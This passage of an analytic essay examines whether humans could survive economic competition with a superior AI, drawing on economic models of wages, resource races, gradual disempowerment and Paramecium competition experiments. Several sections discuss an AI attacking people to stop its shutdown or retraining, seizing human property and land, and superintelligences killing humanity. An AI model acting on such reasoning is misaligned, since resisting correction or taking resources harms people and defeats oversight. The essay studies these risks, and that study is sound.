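In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) thinks computing power could be scarce enough to keep human pay high, even if AI becomes better than people at everything. In his example, an AI could give a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor could give one worth $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would waste $1,000. So the human doctor keeps the job, although the AI is five times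 as good at it.

The argument depends on the $2,000. If companies can keep building chips, they will use them first for the most valuable engineering, then for less and less valuable engineering, until another chip is worth only what it costs. Suppose the computing power for an appointment then costs $2. A patient who pays $2 for an appointment worth $1,000 is $998 better off. The human doctor can't compete even by working for free, because her patients would be only $200 better off.

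Smith replies to this objection that no amount of computing power would defeat his argument. He argues that more AI makes society richer, so people want still more of it and its best uses become more valuable. That would keep the price of computing power up if demand always grew faster than supply. But when companies can add chips at a steady cost, higher demand leads to more chips rather than a permanently higher price. Steve Newman objects in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that Smith relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is strong enough. A lasting shortage of computing power seems to be one of these assumptions.

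Smith's better evidence is that chip factories are hard to build and double in cost about every four years. But each new generation of factories has produced far more computing power than the last, so the cost of a calculation has kept falling.

Even a real shortage protects people only if machines are short of something that people don't need. Smith accepts this. People can do without chips, but they need energy, and he writes that if more energy were all it took to make more computing power, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he said that the danger was less that AI would take all the jobs than that it would use up the land and energy. He called for some legal limit on data centres. Three cases are worth separating:

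| What limits the number of machines | What people can earn | What they must pay to live |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cost of building and running them | No more than the cost of the machine work they replace | Little, if machines can make everything people need |
| Something that only machines need, such as chip factories | Possibly a lot | Machines don't push it up |
| Something that people need too, such as energy or farmland | Less and less as machines multiply | More and more as machines multiply |

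### Low pay and cheap bread

The first case in the table, a wage of $0.20 an hour, is less bleak than it looks. Suppose a person can bake 10 loaves an hour, the machine can bake 100, and making bread takes only labor. At $2 an hour for the machine, a loaf costs 2 cents to make. An hour's pay of $0.20 then buys 10 loaves, as many as the person could have baked in that hour before there were machines.

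The economist Pascual Restrepo proves a general version of this. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, including physical work through machines that it controls, and that computing power grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. "Bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. "Supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality, does not. In the long run AI does all the bottleneck work, perhaps with people working alongside it. If all work is of this kind, total output is

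```
Y = A × (Q + H)
```

- Y is the output of the economy.
- Q is its total computing power.
- H is the computing power it would take to do all the work that people do.
- A is the output from each unit of computing power.

A person earns A times the computing power needed to replace her. This is the same ceiling as before, but Restrepo measures pay in goods rather than dollars. People who do the supplementary work AI leaves them earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise AI would take over that work too.

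Restrepo points out that Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage requires only one of the two sides to specialise, so AI would not have to leave any kind of work to people. When one side is enormous, it produces both goods, and its costs set the price of whatever the small side sells.

People's share of income is H / (Q + H), where H is the computing power of human brains and Q is that of machines, so it shrinks towards zero as Q grows. A human brain may perform up to 10^18 calculations a second, which would put 8 billion people at about 10^28. Restrepo cites an estimate that the economy's computing power could eventually reach 10^54 calculations a second, in which case people would receive about one part in 10^26 of all income. Their shrinking share doesn't by itself mean poverty, because a tiny share of an enormous output can still be a decent living.

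Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. Suppose a small cross-section of them moved to a "no-AGI zone" and worked in the old way, producing as much as people did before AI. In an efficient economy, moving workers around can't raise total output, so the work they left behind must have been worth at least as much as what they produce in the zone. This argument applies to the average wage, so people with particular skills could still lose badly.

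However, the zone needs land and energy. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if these are scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Suppose that bread requires wheat as well as labor, and that this competition raises the rent of wheat fields enough to add $5 to the price of a loaf. Someone who works ten hours at $0.20 an hour could then buy about two fifths of a loaf. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of energy and usable land, which would soften the effect. He also shows that the total of wages and rents would still rise, but this helps only people who own land.

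### Korinek's race for resources

A superior rival by definition competes for resources that humans need, so the third case in the table matters most for displacement. The economist Anton Korinek's *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) provides a framework for this case. It treats both humans and machines as entities that absorb resources, supply work, and grow in number when they get more than they need for upkeep, whereas economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as equipment. In a Darden School of Business article on the framework, Korinek says that food for humans and electricity for machines have the same basic economic function.

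In his simplest example, people and machines do the same work on a fixed amount of land:

```
Y = T^α × (A_h × L_h + A_m × L_m)^(1 − α)
```

- Y is total output.
- T is the amount of land, or of anything else in fixed supply.
- L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines.
- A_h and A_m are the amounts of work that one human and one machine can do.
- α is the share of output that goes to the owners of the land. It lies between 0 and 1.

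The effect on human pay follows in four steps:

1. Each additional machine leaves less land per worker, so the next worker of either kind adds less to output.
2. Machines multiply as long as another one adds more than its upkeep, s_m. They stop when it adds exactly s_m.
3. A person does A_h / A_m as much work as a machine, so she earns s_m × A_h / A_m.
4. She can live on this only if it covers her own upkeep, s_h.

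The condition for human survival on wages is therefore

```
A_h / s_h ≥ A_m / s_m
```

In words, people must do at least as much work per unit of upkeep as machines do. Suppose that upkeep consists only of energy, and that a machine running on 500 watts does the work of ten people. One person's work is then worth 50 watts, but a human body needs about 100 watts to stay alive. If the machine needed 2,000 watts, a person would earn 200 watts, enough to live on. Land does not appear in the condition because it limits the number of workers without changing which kind does more work per unit of upkeep. If the machines also owned the land, they could use the rent to multiply further, and human wages would fall further.

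This is close to Tilman's rule, under which the population that can survive on the least displaces the others. In a human economy, wages that fall below subsistence eventually recover, because hunger reduces the number of workers. Barnett points out that machines remove this protection. They can keep multiplying at wages on which people starve, so wages can fall to the cost of running a machine.

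Korinek calls this a Malthusian race, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth tends to keep people poor by outrunning the food supply. In Korinek's version it is mostly the machines that multiply, and their demand for land and energy raises the price of what people need. Smith gives two examples of markets sending resources to rich people far away and leaving less for the locals. Farming companies use most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves households short. In India in the late nineteenth century, growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions, which could happen without anyone wanting people to starve.

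An economy needs someone or something to use what it produces, but the customer doesn't have to be human or even conscious. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) describes a possible economy run "by the machines for the machines." Machines could dig ore to make power stations, which would power factories that build more digging machines.

When machine productivity keeps growing, Korinek finds that both human pay and human numbers fall towards zero, with three exceptions:

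- Machines never gain property rights, so people keep whatever the machines produce beyond their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into what people consume.
- Machines can't do without some product that requires human labour.

These exceptions correspond to ownership, separate resources and mutual dependence, three of the five proposed ways to survive. Doing a job that a machine could also do is not among them. Work protects people in the long run only if the rival needs it and cannot do it itself.

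Technological progress could delay the fall in wages by making everyone's work more productive. Barnett expects this to keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Even 1 percent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He adds that people could still live well on other income.

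If wages fell below subsistence, people with no other income might not be employed at all. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* that an employer gains nothing by offering a wage so low that workers are too hungry to work.

### Wages on the way to full automation

Wages might rise for a long time before they fall. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model all work as small tasks of varying difficulty. Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level keeps rising. The tasks complement each other, as cooking and washing up do in a restaurant, so cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

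Automation raises wages at first, but it also crowds the same number of people into fewer tasks. Once enough tasks are automated, some people have to take jobs that machines can also do, and everyone's pay drops to what it costs to have a machine do the same work. The more machines and other capital there are, the later this happens. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. Soon afterwards, and before machines can do everything, wages fall by about 85 percent.

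Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

| Future | Tasks that machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising, roughly in line with output |
| AGI in 20 years | All of them within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| AGI in 5 years | All of them within 5 years | Collapse after about three years |
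| A burst of automation | Many at once, but some remain human for a very long time | Collapse, then start to grow again around year 9 |

The last future gives some hope, because wages recover once investment has made capital plentiful again. But a scarce resource such as minerals can stop wages from rising even in the first future, business as usual. When Korinek and Suh add a scarce resource that receives a tenth of all income, wages in that future peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines. Wages can rise rapidly again if AI also automates research, but their model doesn't combine this effect with scarcity, so we can't tell from it which effect would be stronger.

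Rising pay is therefore weak evidence that people are safe. Someone living through the early part of such a transition would see machines take over task after task while wages rose, and might reasonably conclude that the pessimists were wrong.

Restrepo adds that the speed of the fall depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, AI takes over gradually and workers have time to move. If it is plentiful and only the methods are missing, a whole trade can lose its high pay as soon as someone finds the method for its last human task.

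*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models a nearer and less complete change, covering the United States up to 2030 and assuming that AI affects only mental work. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030. Pay in office, sales, professional and management jobs is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other jobs is 34 percent higher. Workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and they leave out rapid progress in robotics, though a superior rival would presumably have good robots.

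*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that a falling share of income and falling wages are separate dangers for workers. Both depend on the "elasticity of substitution", which measures how easily AI can replace workers. With other capital and working hours held fixed, more AI reduces workers' share of income if the elasticity is above 1, but it reduces their wages only if the elasticity is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to other capital. If α is a third, an elasticity between 1 and 3 means that wages rise while workers' share of income falls. A rival that could do any job without human help would be far above both thresholds.

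### Jobs that might remain

The most obvious work for an AI to delegate to humans is physical. An AI that could design a power station but had few robots would need people to pour the concrete. Their pay could be high for a while, because a shortage of human labor would delay everything else. Walking across a building site feels easy to people but takes a great deal of computing, so these jobs might outlast many office jobs.

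Physical jobs would last until robots became cheap. A robot that costs $50,000 and works 20 hours a day for five years costs about $1.40 an hour, plus electricity and repairs. Once such a robot could do a plumber's job, plumbers could not charge much more than that. Some of the best-paid physical work might be building the robots, just as Butler expected people to help machines reproduce out of self-interest.

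Other jobs might remain because people want a human to do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything, but they doubt that all of these jobs would last. If AI judges were clearly fairer, it would be hard to justify leaving defendants to human ones. A robot priest might make deliberate mistakes to pass as human. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

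A more serious difficulty is that the people who want a human priest are other humans. In a village where everyone is a barber, a priest or a singer, the villagers can all pay one another, but they still have to get food and electricity from outside. If machines own the farms and want none of these services, the villagers have nothing to trade for food, however much they value each other's work. Nostalgic jobs can spread income among people, but they don't bring in resources from a rival unless the rival also wants a human for the job.

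Humans might also be employed to take legal responsibility. A surgeon can lose her licence and a company director can go to prison, but it isn't clear what the equivalent penalty would be for software. The law might therefore require a human to approve an operation or sign off a bridge. But one person could sign for thousands of AI systems, so this might not provide many jobs. Her signature would also mean little if she couldn't understand what she was signing. And such rules last only as long as people can enforce them, which premise 4 of the displacement argument puts in doubt.

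Governments could go further and reserve many jobs for people. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that does this to make wages grow as fast as possible. It lets automation run freely for 14 years and then holds it back. Wages keep rising instead of collapsing, but the country eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. A country that did this alone would soon be much poorer and weaker than its neighbours, so the policy would probably need wide international agreement.

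### Would a rival have better uses for what people live on?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would have no lasting use for human workers. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, another online supplement to their book, they argue that AI could get more out of the matter and energy in people by rearranging them into something more efficient. On this view, people could survive as workers only if they were more useful than anything else the AI could make from the same resources.

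A rival might value the land that feeds humans, though it would probably have little use for the matter in their bodies, since it would have a planet full of rock. A wheat field large enough to feed one person provides about 100 watts as food. By a rough estimate, solar panels on the same field could provide 5,000 watts of electricity, enough to run ten of the 500-watt machines in the earlier example, which together do the work of 100 people. A farmhand would have to do as much work as those ten machines to be worth the field.

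The best reply is that the rival's alternatives to human workers also use resources. People already exist, can repair themselves and can learn a new job from a short explanation, while panels and robots first have to be made in factories. If the rival is short of factories but not of land, it gains little by covering the field with panels, and it loses a worker. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss a similar defence of trade between very unequal parties. According to this defence, even if people were like ants to an AGI, it would have limited resources and better things to do than the ants' jobs, so it might gain from trading with them. Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of this idea.

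But if the rival employs a person, it gives up whatever it could have done with her land. It has a reason to employ her only while that loss is smaller than what it would lose by taking time from other work to do her job itself. That may well be true in the early years, when robots are few and there is plenty of empty desert for solar panels. It becomes less likely as robots get cheaper and good land gets scarcer, so Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be right about the long run if the rival keeps expanding and cares only about efficiency.

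Their objection also assumes that the rival can seize the field. If it had to respect people's property, the field's value to machines would benefit its owner, who could charge them rent and would not need a job.

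## Could humans survive as owners, trading partners or protected dependants?

People who can't earn a living by working might still live on what they own, as landlords do. They might also trade something other than labour, or a superior rival might support them because it cared about them a little.

### Living on a small share of a large economy

World output is now about $15,000 a year per person. Suppose that AI makes the economy 1,000 times as large and people's share of the income falls to 1 percent. If they divide it equally, each person gets $150,000, ten times today's average, without anyone working.

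The human share of wealth can keep falling without making human owners poorer. Suppose all property earns 20 percent a year, AIs reinvest all their earnings, and people spend a quarter of theirs. Human wealth then grows by 15 percent a year and AI wealth by 20 percent. After a century, the ratio of human to AI wealth is only 1.4 percent of its starting value, but people are more than a million times as rich as they were.

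This helps only those who own something. The poorer half of humanity has about 2 percent of all wealth, and many people have none, so they would gain nothing even if the value of assets rose a thousandfold. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* predicts that companies with human owners and machine workers will cause extreme inequality. Governments could prevent this by taxing the owners or giving everyone shares at birth.

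Wealth is also less useful if AIs want the same land. If they have 99 percent of all income and bid for fields, people might end up with about 1 percent of the fields. The world has roughly 0.6 hectares of farmland and pasture per person, and 1 percent of that is 60 square metres, too little to feed anyone by ordinary farming. Shares in a chip company might buy less and less land as AIs drive up the price, but a family with its own fields can go on eating, provided it doesn't sell and no tax on the land's market value forces it to.

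### Why AIs might respect human property

A superior rival could seize human property, so humans could live off what they own only if the rival chose not to take it. One reason it might not is that, in an economy with many AIs, the AIs would own property too. Each would have to worry about others seizing its chips and power stations, so all of them would gain from a rule against seizure. If they made an exception for human property, the weaker AIs might fear that their own would be taken next.

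*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a case in which robbing one group harmed others. The Portuguese Inquisition took the property of rich merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general, because they could not collect a debt from a man in an Inquisition prison. But the damage to trade did not stop the Inquisition, which lasted nearly three centuries.

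AIs could also protect their own property without protecting anyone else's. European settlers in North America enforced one another's title deeds while taking land from the people who already lived there. AIs would find it at least as easy to distinguish themselves from humans. Excluding humans might be harder if humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies, since an attack on the human shareholders would then make the AI shareholders worry about their own holdings.

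### Gradual disempowerment

Even if nobody seizes their property, human owners rely on governments to protect them and on markets to supply what they need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on people. Citizens and consumers exert visible control through voting and boycotts, but a government also needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which gives it a reason to educate people and avoid provoking a revolt. Companies need workers, whose wages pay for what the companies sell. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy.

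If AI did the work, governments could live on taxes from AI profits and use AI police, which might not hesitate to fire on a crowd. Companies could make more money by selling to machines than to people. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. As in Hendrycks's argument, firms and countries that insisted on keeping people in charge would lose out to competitors that didn't.

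Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and so depend less on their citizens. They describe a milder outcome, in which people are rich but have little influence, and a worse one, in which people can't afford necessities. The first is a loss of control, and the second could leave few survivors or none.

If the state shared out the wealth that AI produces, which is the obvious remedy, citizens would depend on it for money and would have to please it. A state has to listen to its citizens when it depends on their taxes, but a government funded by AI could stop a critic's payments without losing tax revenue.

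*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose their power. This is a large assumption, because people who have lost their jobs can still vote, and they might tax data centres or stop their construction long before they became powerless. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and rivalry between countries to discourage any one of them from stopping. Much would depend on whether people acted before they lost the power to do so.

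Oil states also differ. Norway was a democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is one, with a public fund that invests the oil money. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens' taxes less. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its army, courts and hospitals, so it doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if the government no longer needed its citizens' work.

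Most rich countries support pensioners, who no longer work, partly because pensioners vote and the workers who pay for them expect to be old one day. AIs would not have that second reason to support humans, because they won't expect to become human.

Perhaps the most hopeful reply is that AI could protect people's rights better than people do. Human soldiers sometimes obey illegal orders, and developers might be able to build AI soldiers that always refuse them. But a government planning to give illegal orders would buy AI soldiers that obey them.

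Kulveit and colleagues argue convincingly that people will lose one of their main protections. Something else might replace it, though they write that nobody yet has a plausible and concrete plan.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

Trade would give AIs a reason of their own to leave people alone. Salib and Goldstein examine this with a game between humans and an AI whose goals differ from its owners'. The AI is strong enough to have a chance of winning a fight, but it might lose. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking means shutting the AI down for good or retraining it to want something else. For the AI, it means permanently ending people's ability to interfere. The numbers measure how well each side does by its own standards:

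| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI doesn't attack, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. So humans do better by attacking in either case, and so does the AI. Both attack and get 1,000 each, though they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here because the winner gets the loser's resources, striking first is an advantage, and fighting destroys much of what there is to win.

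Humans and an AI could promise not to attack each other, but if the AI broke its promise and won, no court would be left to punish it. Threatening the AI with penalties doesn't help either, because under present law an AI is property, and one with unwanted goals can already expect its owner to shut it down.

Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs a right not to be shut down, while humans still make them work. The AI will obey only if this leaves it with more than 1,000, which is what it would get by fighting. Humans will prefer the arrangement to ignoring the AI only if they get more than 3,000. With 5,000 to divide, there is enough for both. But if a surprise attack were worth only 3,999, there would not be enough, and the right could not keep the peace. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right, because everything it gives the AI comes out of their own share.

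One proposal for keeping the peace is to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damage, as companies can. Courts can't enforce a peace treaty between humans and AI, but they can enforce small deals. An AI might design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time. A surprise attack would end this trade. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than the assumed gain from a successful attack. Both sides then do best by keeping the peace, as long as each expects the other to.

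The figure of 1,667 assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that without this assumption, more deals would generally be enough, but that is true only if the players are patient enough. If each deal counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, so attacking for a prize of 5,000 is still better. The result therefore also depends on the volume of trade. A player who values next year's gains 5 percent less than this year's needs about 250 a year from trade to match that prize.

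Trust also matters, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 14,000, 10 percent is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest showing good faith by granting the rights early, while people could still exploit AIs at little risk.

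Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. They also cite a randomised experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence comes from humans dealing with other humans of similar ability.

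### Bargaining with a stronger side

How much people could get from peace depends on each side's chance of winning a war and on how much the war would destroy. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so it should accept any peace that gives it more. If the AI would instead win 99 times out of 100 and the war would destroy only 1 percent, the AI could expect about 98 percent from fighting and would have no reason to accept a peace that left people more than about 2 percent. People could live well on 2 percent of a large enough economy, but only if their share included enough land and energy.

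Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could win easily and had nothing to gain from people. Under premise 4 of the displacement argument, humans could not stop the rival, so Salib and Goldstein's proposal mainly applies to the years before such a rival exists. To prolong those years, they would forbid AIs to buy weapons, and to improve or copy themselves without oversight. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI tried to take over. Losing those chips would harm AI more than people, who can live without them.

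A greater problem is that AIs could displace people by outbidding them for land and energy, as in Korinek's race for resources. Once AIs have bought all the resources they want, people need something else to sell. Here Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, but like Smith they accept that it fails if AI is short of energy.

### Trading with ants

A common objection to the idea that a superior intelligence would trade with humans is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade with Ants*, answers that we would if we could talk to them. Ants could clean pipes, chase insects off crops or carry glue into a crack. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace guesses that for $5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs, more cheaply than a human cleaner. We can kill ants but can't force them to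 do this work, and we can't hire them because they wouldn't understand the offer and might not remember it five minutes later. Unlike people and ants, people and AI can already talk to each other.

So a huge difference in power does not by itself rule out trade. But ants can do things that people can't, such as walk through a narrow pipe, and Grace concedes that people may one day be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. By then, AI could make robots small enough to go through the pipe.

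Grace also points out that a creature with no useful skills can still offer to get out of the way. If ants could understand such an offer, we would put a plate of honey in the garden to get them out of the kitchen. They would be better off than if we had poisoned them, though they would still have lost the kitchen. An AI that wanted a valley might likewise pay the inhabitants to leave. It would have a reason to do so as long as they could make eviction difficult, and they would benefit from the payment if they had somewhere else to live.

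### Avoiding and ignoring each other

Powerful agents often avoid conflict with each other. In *Serious Games*, Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2026) apply the Hawk-Dove game to humans and AI. Biologists use this game to explain why animals threaten each other more often than they fight to the death. Suppose two stags want a meadow worth 10 points, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that takes away 50 points. Aggressive stags do well among timid ones but badly among other aggressive ones. In the game, the population settles when 10/50, or a fifth, of the stags are aggressive.

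If a stag lost only 1 point when it lost a fight, every stag would do better by being aggressive. A superior rival would be in much the same position if people could barely hurt it, so the game gives people little reason for hope once they are weak. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof also discuss the War of Attrition, in which two sides wait until one gives up. Machines would be better suited to waiting than people, because people need food.

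Agents can also ignore each other. We have no dealings with most species in the sea, and a superior rival might take as little notice of us. But we leave most of those species alone because we don't need their habitats. People who drain a marsh ignore its frogs too, so being ignored is safe only if our niche overlaps little with the rival's.

### The price of sparing the Earth

A rival might keep people even if it gained nothing from them, and the cost could be very small. Imagine that AIs have surrounded the Sun with solar panels to collect all its light. To spare the Earth, they would have to leave a gap for the sunlight that falls on it. By the time sunlight reaches us, it has spread over a sphere with a radius of 149.6 million kilometres. The Earth blocks a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres, so its share is

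```
π × 6,371² / (4π × 149,600,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10
```

This is less than one two-billionth of the Sun's output. An AI that gave it up would lose as much energy each year as the Sun emits in about 14 thousandths of a second.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky accepts that Earth receives only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, but argues that this gives people little hope. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and Arnault won't send you that much just because he can afford it. Likewise, Yudkowsky argues, a superintelligence that doesn't want to preserve people won't leave them sunlight just because they need so little of it.

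That argument holds for an AI that doesn't care about people at all. But Arnault spends money on things he cares about. In 2019 his family and his company promised €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral, nearly three million times $77.18. An AI would need to care about people only slightly to spare them. If it valued their survival a billionth as much as everything else it could do with the Sun's energy, sparing the Earth would be worth about twice as much to it as the sunlight it gave up.

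A trace of concern for humans does not seem far-fetched, since AI systems learn from human writing and developers train them to be helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another online supplement to their book, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, and say that most of the unlikely scenarios in which some people survive would still be catastrophic.

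An AI that cared only slightly about humans might also protect very few of them. It could satisfy that concern by keeping ten thousand humans in a sealed habitat, or human DNA in a vault, and give up far less energy than it would by leaving the Earth its sunlight. If it valued company or gratitude, it might design creatures that were better company and more grateful than humans.

The AI might want the Sun's mass as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that a superintelligence would need that mass to make computers. If it took the Sun apart, there would be no sunlight left. But it could replace the Earth's share by fusing less than 300 kilograms of hydrogen a second, a trivial amount compared with the Sun's mass, so keeping people alive would still take very little of its resources.

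Preserving humans would set an AI back much more at the beginning, while it still depended on the Earth's land and metals. Leaving half of these to people might halve its industry, which would put it one year behind if that industry doubled every year. An AI with billions of years ahead of it could easily accept the delay, unless another AI used the year to overtake it.

### When groups that support people have rivals

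In a scenario published in Scientific American, AI runs two countries whose people no longer contribute much to the economy. One country devotes itself to its people's every need. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it becomes more powerful and might take over the first. Eventually it might get rid of its own people as well.

How fast the generous country falls behind depends on how much its people cost. Suppose that a group that spends nothing on people grows by 10 percent a year, and that spending a tenth of its surplus on them makes its growth a tenth slower. If two groups start out equal, the generous one falls to half the size of the other after this long:

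| Share of surplus spent on people | Years until the generous group is half as large |
|---|---|
| One third | 23 |
| 10 percent | 76 |
| 1 percent | 760 |
| 4.5 × 10^-10 (the Earth's sunlight) | 17 billion |

The last figure exceeds the age of the universe. Competition is therefore a serious danger to people while AIs are confined to the Earth, but much less of one if AIs come to use the Sun's whole output and people ask only for the share that reaches the Earth. If people instead wanted a tenth of everything, AIs would have to give up a tenth of their resources however far they expanded.

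A group that spared the Earth would also have to defend it against groups that didn't care about people. Being slightly larger would not help the protector much if the other group was willing to fight and the protector wasn't.

Competition also works against human ownership. A company that pays dividends to people has less to invest than one that keeps all its profits. Today's companies need investors to get started, who eventually want dividends. But Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems may effectively own themselves. Such systems could borrow from one another.

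Trade is more likely to survive competition than ownership or protection, because AIs that gain from trading with people grow faster than AIs that refuse to. Scientific American therefore advises people to keep some economic role. But, as with jobs, the advantage disappears once AIs have better uses for the resources people live on.

### A dominant power or an enforced agreement

A single dominant power could devote as many resources to people as it liked, because no competitor would put pressure on it to abandon them. But there would also be no other power to take their side, so their fate would depend on whether this one cared about them and continued to do so. To stay dominant, it would have to stop every new competitor in time, including any that arose among its own copies and successors.

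Several competing groups could instead agree to share the cost of supporting people, so that none fell behind by doing so. Companies within a country already share costs in a similar way through taxes that help to support pensioners, and a company that refuses to pay ends up in court. This is harder between countries. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinational companies, but in January 2025 the US government declared that the deal had no force in the United States.

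AI groups could enforce such an agreement only if they caught cheats before the cheats became too strong to punish. They would have more time to do this if supporting people took a smaller share of each group's surplus. In the example above, a cheat needs about a century to get 10 percent ahead if that support takes 1 percent of the surplus, but only three years if it takes a third. The agreement would also have to cover groups that formed later.

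Enforcement prevents any one group from abandoning people while the others go on paying, but all the groups could still decide together to stop paying, which would save each of them money. The agreement would last only if at least one member with the power to block changes cared about people, or if people had a veto they could enforce themselves.

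## Laboratory and simulation experiments on competition

Nobody can test by experiment whether humanity would survive competition with a superior intelligence. But biologists have put simpler competitors together in a vessel since the 1930s, and computer scientists have run similar experiments with programs. These experiments test whether a weaker competitor dies out as the equations predict, and what can save it.

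### Gause's tubes

*Paramecium* is a single-celled pond creature that eats bacteria. Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), put 20 *Paramecium caudatum* and 20 of the smaller *Paramecium aurelia* together in tubes holding 5 cubic centimetres of weak salt solution. Every day for 25 days he took out a tenth of the contents, counted the animals in it, and gave the rest fresh liquid with a fixed amount of bacteria. In other tubes he kept each species alone. These are the average counts per sample:

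| Day | *Caudatum* alone | *Caudatum* with *aurelia* | *Aurelia* with *caudatum* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 50 | 92 |
| 8 | 137 | 124 | 221 |
| 16 | 179 | 55 | 363 |
| 25 | 180 | 20 | 350 |

At first, *caudatum* grew better with *aurelia* than alone. On day 5 it was more than twice as numerous in the mixed tubes, apparently because the bacteria were too dense for it and *aurelia* helped to thin them out. By day 8 the two species together were eating all the food Gause gave them, and *caudatum* declined from then on, so the first five days were a poor guide to the outcome. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages can rise and then collapse in much the same way.

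*Caudatum* was alive on day 25, at a ninth of the numbers it reached alone. In a second series, with less food and a less acidic liquid, Gause found none in his sample on day 16, though tubes with twice as much food still had a few. He concluded that one species always displaced the other entirely. That goes slightly beyond these counts, although *caudatum* was losing in all of them.

In *gauseR*, Mühlbauer, Schulze and colleagues (2020) fitted competition equations that closely matched the first series. The predator-prey equations fit much worse for mites living on a grid of oranges, where the numbers rose and fell in irregular cycles. Such equations suit a well-stirred tube better than a habitat divided into many separate patches.

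### Why *caudatum* lost

Gause's explanation depends on his removing a tenth of both populations every day. He compared the species by volume, because *aurelia* is smaller. In the second series, the food in a tube could support 64 units of *caudatum* or 105 units of *aurelia*, so each unit of *caudatum* needed about 1.64 times as much food. If food were all that mattered, neither species would have had an advantage once the tube was full, and under the equations their proportions would have stopped changing. But *aurelia* could multiply about 40 percent faster, so after each removal it replaced its losses and took some of the food that *caudatum* had been using.

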